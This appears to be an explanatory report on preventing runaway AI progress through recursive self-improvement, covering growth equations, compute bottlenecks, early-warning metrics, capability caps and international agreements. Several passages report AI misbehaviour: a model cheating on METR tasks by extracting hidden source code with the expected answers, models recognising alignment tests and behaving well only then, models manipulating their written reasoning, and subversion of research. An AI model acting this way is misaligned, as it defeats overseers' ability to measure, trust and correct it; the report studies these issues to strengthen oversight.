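# Early-warning indicators, capability caps and international coordination as tools to prevent runaway AI progress

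## What is a runaway regime, and how are these tools meant to prevent it?

AI development enters a runaway regime when each gain in capability speeds up the next and progress becomes too fast for humans to oversee. This could happen through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next. In full RSI, no human takes part. The process could accelerate because a system that is better at AI research finishes its successor sooner, and that successor works faster still.

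This report covers three of the tools that people have proposed to prevent a runaway. Early-warning indicators are quantities that are measurable now and that change before the runaway begins. Caps are limits that a developer may not exceed on computing power, capability, the share of research that AI does or the pace of progress. International coordination means agreements that hold several developers and states to the same caps.

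Full RSI has not happened. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, both said so in 2026 and described their own work as moving towards it.

### Building a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest existing capability. It starts out as a neural network, a huge array of adjustable numbers that can't yet do anything useful. Training software repeatedly feeds it text, checks how well it predicted what came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. All of this takes computing power ("compute"), data, algorithms and people who decide what to try.

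OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), thinks compute matters most to AI progress. In *An Alien Mind*, he treats new algorithms largely as discoveries along the path to bigger computers. He also calls AI "grown more than designed". Developers don't specify what the finished system will do, so large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise them. They learn much of what a new model can do only after building it.

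The human share of AI R&D includes much more than writing code. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt by the research group Epoch AI to list the tasks involved, groups more than sixty of them into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing results and communicating them.

AI has moved furthest into the middle of that list. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic also tests each new model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible without breaking it. The model tested in May 2025 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times, and by April 2026 a newer one achieved about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. At OpenAI, AI agents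 (models that carry out tasks on their own) worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

These figures measure activity rather than progress. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Humans still do most of the deciding, which is the first phase on Epoch AI's list. At OpenAI, for example, high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write.

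### Assisting, leading and full RSI

In public arguments about recursive self-improvement (RSI), people often fail to distinguish between AI that assists researchers, AI that leads research projects, and AI that does research without humans.

Epoch AI rates the automation of each task from 0 to 5, which helps distinguish partial automation from full recursive self-improvement (RSI). At 2, AI speeds up parts of a task while a person leads the work. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. At 5, it completes the whole task with little or no human involvement. A 5 on one task is still far from full RSI, which would require a 5 on every task that the next model depends on, including choosing what to build, and then again for the model after that.

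OpenAI's milestones fall along this scale. In September 2026 the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system still needs supervision, and over the preceding six months more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI intends it to work under human supervision, so it would not be full RSI either.

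Two experiments give conflicting evidence about how well AI can lead a research project today. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. The other experiment comes from *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). Researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers and asked the people who wrote the papers to grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed at the research. They did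 not learn from feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's agents were trying to raise a score on a problem and rubric chosen by humans, while the agents in the other study had to work out for themselves what would count as an answer. The winning method in Anthropic's study also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Salvaggio concludes that skill at tasks that can be checked automatically does not necessarily carry over to the judgement that self-improvement requires.

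Anthropic replies that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this incremental work well. It adds that its models' judgement may also be improving. The company collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for that of April 2026. Where the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These results suggest some improvement from a low base, but they depend on Claude's assessment of its own family of models.

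Inconsistent use of the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) makes this harder to follow. Some companies count any contribution by AI to the next model as RSI, while others reserve the term for full autonomy, according to Associated Press reporting carried by Mint. In the loose sense, RSI is not new; the computer scientist John Thickstun told the AP that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. OpenAI has used the term in both senses, so its two statements on the subject can both be true. In its June 2026 policy blueprint, discussed in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement in today's systems". Three months later, it said that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today".

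### From Good's argument to the statements of 2026

An early version of the idea came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

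The argument is short and its first steps are hard to fault, but it doesn't specify how much better each new machine will be than the one that designed it, how long the design will take, or how much compute it will need. Each improvement might also be harder to find than the last. Whether progress runs away or slows down depends on these quantities, which economists and forecasters now put into growth equations.

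*RSI Is the New AGI* recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made recursive self-improvement (RSI) a central concept in the 2000s and 2010s. His version began with a "seed AI" that would start the chain of self-improvement. For decades this was a thought experiment about a machine that nobody knew how to build.

In June 2026 Anthropic published company data on recursive self-improvement (RSI). It wrote that "We are not there yet" and that RSI is not inevitable, but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It described three possible futures. The trend could stall, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely. AI could do most of the work while people still choose directions and judge results, which is where the company thinks things are heading. Or AI could take over the whole development process, and compute would then set the pace. Anthropic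 wants the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing, and said it would expect to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, that Anthropic's warning was not "a genuine call to slow down". The company had filed for a stock-market listing days earlier, so it is fair to want figures from outside it. METR, an independent evaluator, has since supplied an estimate, though Anthropic commissioned it.

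OpenAI made several statements about recursive self-improvement (RSI) that September. Pachocki expected that the current speed of progress could be sustained into RSI and called for "extreme caution". The company admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI until it can be done safely, and asked governments for common measures of progress and shared rules on when development should slow or stop. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* reported that, later that month, OpenAI warned that RSI could take research beyond what people can collectively understand.

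### Two ways out of the controllable region

In this report, the controllable region is the range of capability, automation and pace within which people can still understand, correct and stop AI development. Development can leave this region by speeding up, or even at a steady speed if oversight falls behind.

In Good's route to a runaway regime, progress speeds up. Suppose each generation of models halves the time needed to build the next, starting from twelve months. Four generations then take less than two years, and the fourth takes six weeks, which is hardly enough time to test a model, let alone pass a law about it. No one has observed such a regular pattern, and the parts of a process that have not sped up strongly limit how fast the whole can go, a rule computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If people keep a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the whole process runs only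 ten times faster. Anthropic has already met this limit, because its agents write so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

The slower route needs no feedback loop. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the process needs and the oversight it gets. For example, a company's agents might produce 1,000 code changes a week, a number that rises by 500 each quarter, while its reviewers can read 2,000 a week. The growth is steady, but after a year the agents produce 3,000 changes a week and a third of them go unread.

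Besides the problem of volume, researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Monitoring tools can also become less reliable. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that its models write out before they act. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less dependable because the reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating it, and they can do more without writing anything down. All three would be problems however fast AI progresses.

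Automation can also narrow the gap. AI agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them around the clock, which no human employee would accept. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But Chan and colleagues note that companies may put the time researchers save into capabilities instead of oversight.

Both routes involve the human reviewer, who slows the loop down and understands what is happening in it. If a company in a hurry removes the reviewer without an equally good substitute, the loop speeds up and the company loses oversight of it.

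### Why each tool needs the others

OpenAI published its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays without attaching an action to that value or any higher one. The measures that Chan and colleagues propose, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital and the number of times AI systems subvert the research process, have no actions attached either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that nobody has settled what value would indicate too much risk. An indicator changes what a company does only once it has a threshold, a value fixed in advance at which the company must take a stated action.

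A limit without an indicator fails in a different way, because no one can tell whether it is working. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined work on the model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, and the total barely changed. OpenAI meant the restriction as a security measure. If the aim had been to slow research, the restriction would have done almost nothing, and OpenAI would not have known that without the allocation figures.

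Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would do little except change which company leads. A joint pause needs a way to verify that the others have stopped, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It also has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The trigger is an indicator with a threshold, so governments that want an agreement need that indicator measured first.

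Some recent proposals combine these tools. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) suggests limiting how far AI may exceed people and requiring proof of sufficient safeguards at each successive capability threshold. The common measure would be perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, used alongside other tests. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, draws on the example of aviation. It proposes mandatory outside testing for models above a certain amount of compute, with automated research as one of four risks to test for, and a government power to block deployment. If deployment means release to the public, a company could still use a blocked model to develop its successor. The loop depends on this kind of internal deployment, a developer's own use of its models. Waiting periods are meant to address this by barring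 a new model from such work for a fixed time.

### An imagined case

Alder and Birch are hypothetical developers in different countries that use the same capability test. A "step" is a fixed gain on that test. Alder's last three steps took twelve, nine and six months, with the latest ending this March. Over the same period, the share of changes to its training code that a human reads fell from 95% to 70%.

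Under a rule Alder had already set for itself, it freezes the compute that AI agents may use for research if a step takes less than eight months or human review drops below 80%. The freeze lasts until review is back above 90%. In March, step time and review both fall below their thresholds, so Alder imposes the freeze.

Birch, which is slightly behind Alder, has no such rule. By June it has caught up, and Alder's investors want to know why the company has stopped advancing. Alder can offer its government readings that outside evaluators have confirmed. The government shares them with Birch's government, which sends evaluators into Birch and learns that human review there has fallen to 60%. In September the two states sign an agreement. Both companies accept the same test, thresholds and freeze, evaluators get access to both companies' compute records, and a joint panel decides when to lift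 the freeze.

The joint limit came six months after the alarm, and in that time Birch went from half a step behind to half a step ahead. A ten-month threshold would have triggered the alarm the previous September, at the end of the nine-month step, and the same talks could have finished by March. But it would also have caused more false alarms, since one good idea or new data center can shorten a single step without any feedback loop.

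## When would AI progress start to run away?

The imagined developer Alder saw its steps on a capability test shrink from twelve months to nine and then six. That looks like the start of a runaway, but steps of a fixed size can also get shorter while growth is losing force. Telling the two apart takes a growth equation, and the usual one is

dI/dt = a·I^p

Here *I* is capability, *a* sets the overall pace, and *p* measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Dividing both sides by *I* gives the percentage growth rate, a·I^(p−1). If *p* is below 1, this rate falls as capability rises, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. If *p* equals 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If *p* is above 1, the rate rises with capability, and each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period,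 which mathematicians call finite-time blow-up.

Take *I* = 1 at the start and *a* = 0.5 a year, so that all three cases begin at the same rate.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

In the last column, capability equals 1/(1 − t/4)², where *t* is the number of years, so it grows toward infinity as *t* approaches four. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation would stop being accurate at some point before year four, when chips, electricity or ideas ran short. Nobody can work out from the equation how far capability would get before that happened.

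After one year the highest figure is only 14% above the lowest, and exponential growth with a slightly larger *a* of 0.575 would also give 1.78. A benchmark with ordinary measurement error could easily miss the difference. The gap is clear by year two, but by then half the time before the explosion has passed in the explosive case.

Shrinking steps can mislead in the other direction, by setting off Alder's alarm when the growth rate is falling. With *p* = 0.5, the gains from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 take about 20, 15 and 13 months, although the growth rate falls throughout.

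Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number", like the one in epidemiology, that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. A system can pass that point before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid below it, for instance because a company is buying more chips.

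### Can anyone measure the exponent?

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) try to turn the growth equation into tests that a data-center operator could run on its own records. They show that if capability I grows at least as fast as a·I^p, with *p* above 1, it becomes infinite within I₀^(1−p) / (a(p−1)) years, where I₀ is the starting level. For the last column of the table, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.5), or four years. If the growth rate never exceeds a fixed multiple of capability, capability can't become infinite in finite time.

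Jafari and colleagues then add physical limits. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the power that reaches the chips, after conversion and cooling losses, limits how many bits they can erase per second. Memory bandwidth and data links set two more limits, and the lowest of the three determines the maximum rate of useful processing. Capability can't grow faster than this rate multiplied by Φ(I), a factor for how well a system of capability *I* turns processing into further improvement. They use this bound to prove that power caps and throttles can rule out blow-up.

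The proof works only if Φ passes an integral test, which it does when it grows no faster than capability itself. If Φ(I) is instead I^1.5, a power cap limits *a* but doesn't change the exponent. Halving *a* from 0.5 to 0.25 then delays the blow-up from year four to year eight. The guarantee therefore covers only systems whose feedback someone has already shown to be weak, and people disagree about how strong the feedback is. A fixed limit on power or compute might delay runaway progress by years without removing the danger.

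The value of *p* also depends on the scale used to measure capability, which has no natural unit. Jafari and colleagues wrongly state that their estimates of *p* don't depend on how one weights the benchmarks or rescales the error scores. Taking the logarithm of capability, J = log I, turns the growth equation into dJ/dt = a·e^((p−1)J). A history with *p* = 1 then rises in a straight line, which means an exponent of 0, and a history with *p* = 1.5 no longer has a fixed exponent. Squaring capability instead changes an exponent of 1.5 to 1.25. Moving the zero point also changes the measured slope, and the paper puts its zero at an arbitrary reference date, where log I is undefined.

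The date of the blow-up is the same on both scales, since *I* and log *I* both go to infinity in year four. But before then, an operator can observe only the slope so far.

The capability measure that the paper proposes has a maximum, so it can't blow up. It adds up, on a logarithmic scale, how far a model's errors on a set of benchmarks have fallen towards a floor that no system can get below. Say a model gets 20% of the answers wrong at the reference date, and the floor is 5% because some of the questions are faulty. The score can then rise by at most ln(20/5), about 1.39, however capable later models become. In a real runaway, the measure would flatten as error rates approached the floor, and a developer could pass the paper's test and be certified as safe for that reason alone.

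Economists avoid part of this problem by measuring progress in software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. On one simple version of this measure, algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Doubling efficiency means halving the compute needed, so the unit is much less arbitrary than a benchmark score.

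### Software that improves itself on fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what happens once AI can do all the work of AI research, if the stock of chips then stays the same. Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools around a model. When software gets twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or a smaller number of better ones who get as much done.

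In one toy model, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, it arrives in a month and a half. The one after that takes four and a half papers, which four researchers finish in just over a month. If this pattern held, infinitely many doublings would be complete eight months after the start. If the second and third doublings instead take six and eighteen papers, they need three months and four and a half months, so progress slows.

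Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The workforce doubles at each step, so progress speeds up if the work needed for the next doubling rises by less than a factor of two, and slows down if it rises by more. Eth and Davidson express this as *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. When *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, even with no new hardware. If *I* in the growth equation stands for software, then p = 2 − 1/r, and the three columns of the table correspond to *r* = 2/3, 1 and 2.

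Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human effort has grown. For image recognition, an Epoch AI analysis that measured effort by the number of publishing researchers gave a central value of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central values for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. Most of these fields use somewhat different methods from those behind today's frontier models.

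Eth and Davidson raise the estimate to between 1 and 4, to allow for kinds of progress that the efficiency figures miss. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical progress took place while researchers were also getting more chips. These adjustments are judgement calls, and they affect the estimate about as much as the data do. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed and people don't decide to prevent it.

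Training time is another obstacle, since developers need months to train a large model. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the last, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each run takes nine tenths as long as the last, the limit is twenty months. This works only if *r* stays above 1 even after some of the gains go into saving time.

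### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research requires experiments, which need chips. A million AI systems doing research on today's chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts the objection in terms of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and thinking. If σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, total research effort has a ceiling however many researchers there are. An explosion would then happen only if better software made further ideas so much easier to find that this alone sped up progress. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed group of human researchers could then have set off an explosion too.

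Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought far more compute per employee, and the estimate was 2.58, which means that the two are easy to substitute. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. With the same 27 company-years of data, the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values make no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that more thinking can't make up for a lack of experiments.

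So the data support either side, depending on how large a useful experiment has to be. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was one third of its training compute in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ, but the gap is very large, and the result depends on this quantity.

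Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated *r* for the middle case, in which σ equals 1. Using counts of published papers, they got central values above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. They also made an estimate from OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while efficiency in language models roughly tripled, which puts *r* just below 1. They then accounted for AI systems adding research labor but no compute. Since compute makes up about two thirds of research spending, this adjustment divides every estimate by three, bringing them all below 1.

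Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. They also point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. They add that AI researchers with time to spare could design experiments more carefully and stop the failing ones early.

The first reply doesn't help if experiments have to be near the size of the largest models. Better algorithms make the experiments and the largest models equally more efficient, so a given stock of chips can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. The other two replies are stronger because they suggest that AI researchers could get steadily better at learning about large models from small ones. Whitfill and Wu hold that skill constant. The bottleneck loosens if the skill rises with capability, but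 nobody has measured whether it does. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much progress each group makes.

Scarce compute could also slow progress because some algorithms help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop raising capability once they need more training compute than is available. They add that researchers may have found such algorithms because they were looking for ways to use growing compute. With fixed compute, AI researchers might look for different algorithms.

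### The economic model from METR

Eth and Davidson and the people who stress compute mostly accept the same kind of equation. They disagree about *r* when hardware stays fixed, and about σ, which largely determines how much a shortage of chips lowers *r*. Cunningham and colleagues consider how much research effort rises when models become more capable, a third number for which there is even less evidence. Two of the nine authors work at METR, which published their notes on the paper in July (METR, 2026).

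Their model doesn't require AI to do all the research. It follows one trip round the loop, from better algorithms to more capable models, from those to more research effort, and from that to better algorithms again. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if the product of three factors is above 1:

- the return to research, which is the same quantity as *r*;
- the rise in research effort for a given rise in capability;
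- the rise in capability for a given rise in algorithmic efficiency.

The product doesn't depend on the capability scale, because stretching the scale would increase the third factor and shrink the second to match. This avoids the problem with Jafari and colleagues' exponent.

The paper sets the first factor to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. It bases the third on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to that score. To keep up the pace without more people or chips, those seven points would have to triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

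The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI had no effect on research productivity at the start of that period and had quadrupled it by the end, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey, productivity rose 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

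That conclusion is fragile. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and if the same fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the figure would be 15%. The conclusion depends just as much on the return to research. If that return were 2 instead of 1, the critical value would fall to just under 8%, and 9% would exceed it. Most of the data used to estimate the return also come from before AI agents did much of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

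A second way to estimate the middle factor uses the share of its research budget that a developer spends on running AI researchers. Older studies imply that one point on the index has about the same effect as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by the budget share gives the effect on total research effort. By this estimate, the share would have to be at least half for the effect to reach 15%. Companies could report this share, but none publishes it.

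METR's notes describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. According to the notes, the most uncertain link is how capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress, and a long, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

Passing the critical value might produce only a temporary burst of growth, because Amdahl's law applies to training too. If AI can improve only one of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, training can become at most twice as efficient. A low-level program that already runs at 50% of its theoretical maximum can also improve only twofold. METR found some evidence of such limits when it had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to spending on human labour held up much better.

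Better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips for developing better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop can push the total above 1 even when the software loop alone is below 1. They expect it to work more slowly, because companies have to earn the money and build the data centers first.

### Fast growth that stays finite

Progress can outpace oversight in any of the three cases. The exponent *p* determines whether growth accelerates, but the time people have to react also depends heavily on *a*.

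Eth and Davidson give an example in which *r* is 0.7, so progress fizzles. They assume that the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month, and the next four then take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves roughly 30-fold in less than a year. By their rough estimate in 2025, frontier systems were improving at a broadly similar yearly rate with the help of new chips, but the growth in their example would start from systems that could already do all of AI research.

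Software progress may still speed up greatly even if compute is a bottleneck. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a case in which thinking can't fully replace compute, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then make software progress up to about 30 times faster. At that speed, a year's worth of progress would take twelve days. During a three-month government review of a new model, developers would make more than seven years' worth of progress at the old pace.

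Physical limits may be far away as well. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before it reached them. At the recent rate of about ten times a year, counting both chips and software, that is 6 to 16 years of progress. If even six years of progress happened in one or two, the acceleration would still end eventually, but regulators, courts and legislatures would have very little time to adapt.

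## Which indicators could give early warning?

If several years of AI progress could happen in one, a warning has to come well before the acceleration does. The indicator should also be hard to game and open to checking by someone outside the company, because a company that must freeze its research at a certain reading has a motive to keep the reading low. False alarms also have to be rare. If each monthly reading has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. After two or three false alarms, few managers would stop a training run because of another.

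Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for AI research automation and recommend reading them in combination. They concede that many of the metrics lag, because they record automation that has already happened. The table groups the metrics by what they measure. Its entries are rough judgements, based mainly on the limitations Chan and colleagues list. "Misalignment" here means a model pursues something other than what its developers intend, and "subversion" covers acts such as sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour.

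| Group | Metric | Moves early? | How to game it | Likely false alarm | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on research tasks | Yes | Train on the test | Tests are tidier than real work | Easy with access to the model |
| Capability | Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Yes | Pick tasks that suit people | Unskilled participants | Possible but costly |
| Practice | Staff surveys | No | Choose the wording | Staff overrate their gains | Needs access to staff |
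| Practice | AI use in high-stakes decisions | Before full RSI | Understate AI's part | AI advice that changes nothing | Needs access to staff |
| Practice | Researchers' time | No | Mislabel activities | A change of priorities | Needs company data |
| Practice | Headcount and performance | No | Difficult | Ordinary layoffs | Partly, from public profiles |
| Practice | Distribution of compute | Partly | Relabel jobs | A fall in customer demand | Needs company data |
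| Practice | Capital share of spending | No | Move costs between budgets | A bigger training run | Needs company accounts |
| Pace | Compute efficiency | No | Select favourable benchmarks | Gains that come only with scale | Roughly, from public models |
| Oversight | Staged attacks on monitoring | Yes | Stage weak attacks | Unrealistic attacks | Needs deep access |
| Oversight | Misalignment tests | Yes | Train on the test | Contrived scenarios | Easy with access to the model |
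| Oversight | Defects in AI's work | Partly | Look less carefully | Stricter review | Needs company data |
| Oversight | Subversion incidents | Partly | Look less carefully | Better detection | Needs company data |
| Oversight | Permission lists | Partly | Leave out exceptions | More reliable AI | Needs company data |

No metric does well in every column. The metrics that change early mostly measure behaviour under test conditions, while those based on real work tend to change late.

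### Time horizons and the trouble with tests

Test scores move first because a company can't hand a task to a model until the model can do it. The best-known score is the time horizon, which expresses AI ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced it.

METR, where most of them worked, starts with more than a hundred self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, nearly all of which a program can grade. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

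P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the agent should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. This measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people timed were new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new contractor than by an experienced employee.

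The method needs tasks that the newest models fail, and METR is running out of them. It enlarged its collection in January 2026 but acknowledged that the new version still had relatively few such tasks (METR, 2026). Since May it has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

By June, cheating was making time horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust. Whether the model triggered a rule requiring action at 40 hours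 would have depended on how the evaluator scored cheating.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because timing one person on a 200-hour task takes five working weeks, and the person may fail. METR and Epoch AI have built one set of long tasks in which agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), current agents can complete some of the tasks that would take people weeks.

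High benchmark scores can also raise a false alarm, because automatic tests check less than a colleague reviewing the code would. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

Existing benchmarks give the least coverage to the research skills that matter most for early warning. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government and research groups. They arrange research work on a ladder with four rungs: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Full automation needs all four, so data from the top rungs may arrive only shortly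 before it happens. As a partial substitute, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to get from each rung to the next.

Misalignment tests are also less informative when models can recognise them. A November 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, covering 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like bait. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will score well however it behaves in real use. A low rate of misbehaviour in these tests therefore means less as models improve, though a high rate is still worth acting on. When METR assessed the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, it gave such tests little weight and relied more on incidents from real use and on cheating in its own tasks.

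### Trials that understate and surveys that overstate

A controlled trial compares people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. The most useful early-warning indicator is the gap between AI alone and the mixed teams. If the person in a mixed team reviews the AI's work, a lead for the mixed teams means that the review still improves the work. Once the gap closes, a company loses a commercial reason to keep the reviewer. The result depends on the participants' skill and the choice of tasks, and skilled participants are expensive.

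Trials also get harder to run as AI gets better. In a trial by METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the trial understates the gain. Such a bias is dangerous in an early-warning indicator because it could delay the warning, and METR expects the bias to grow.

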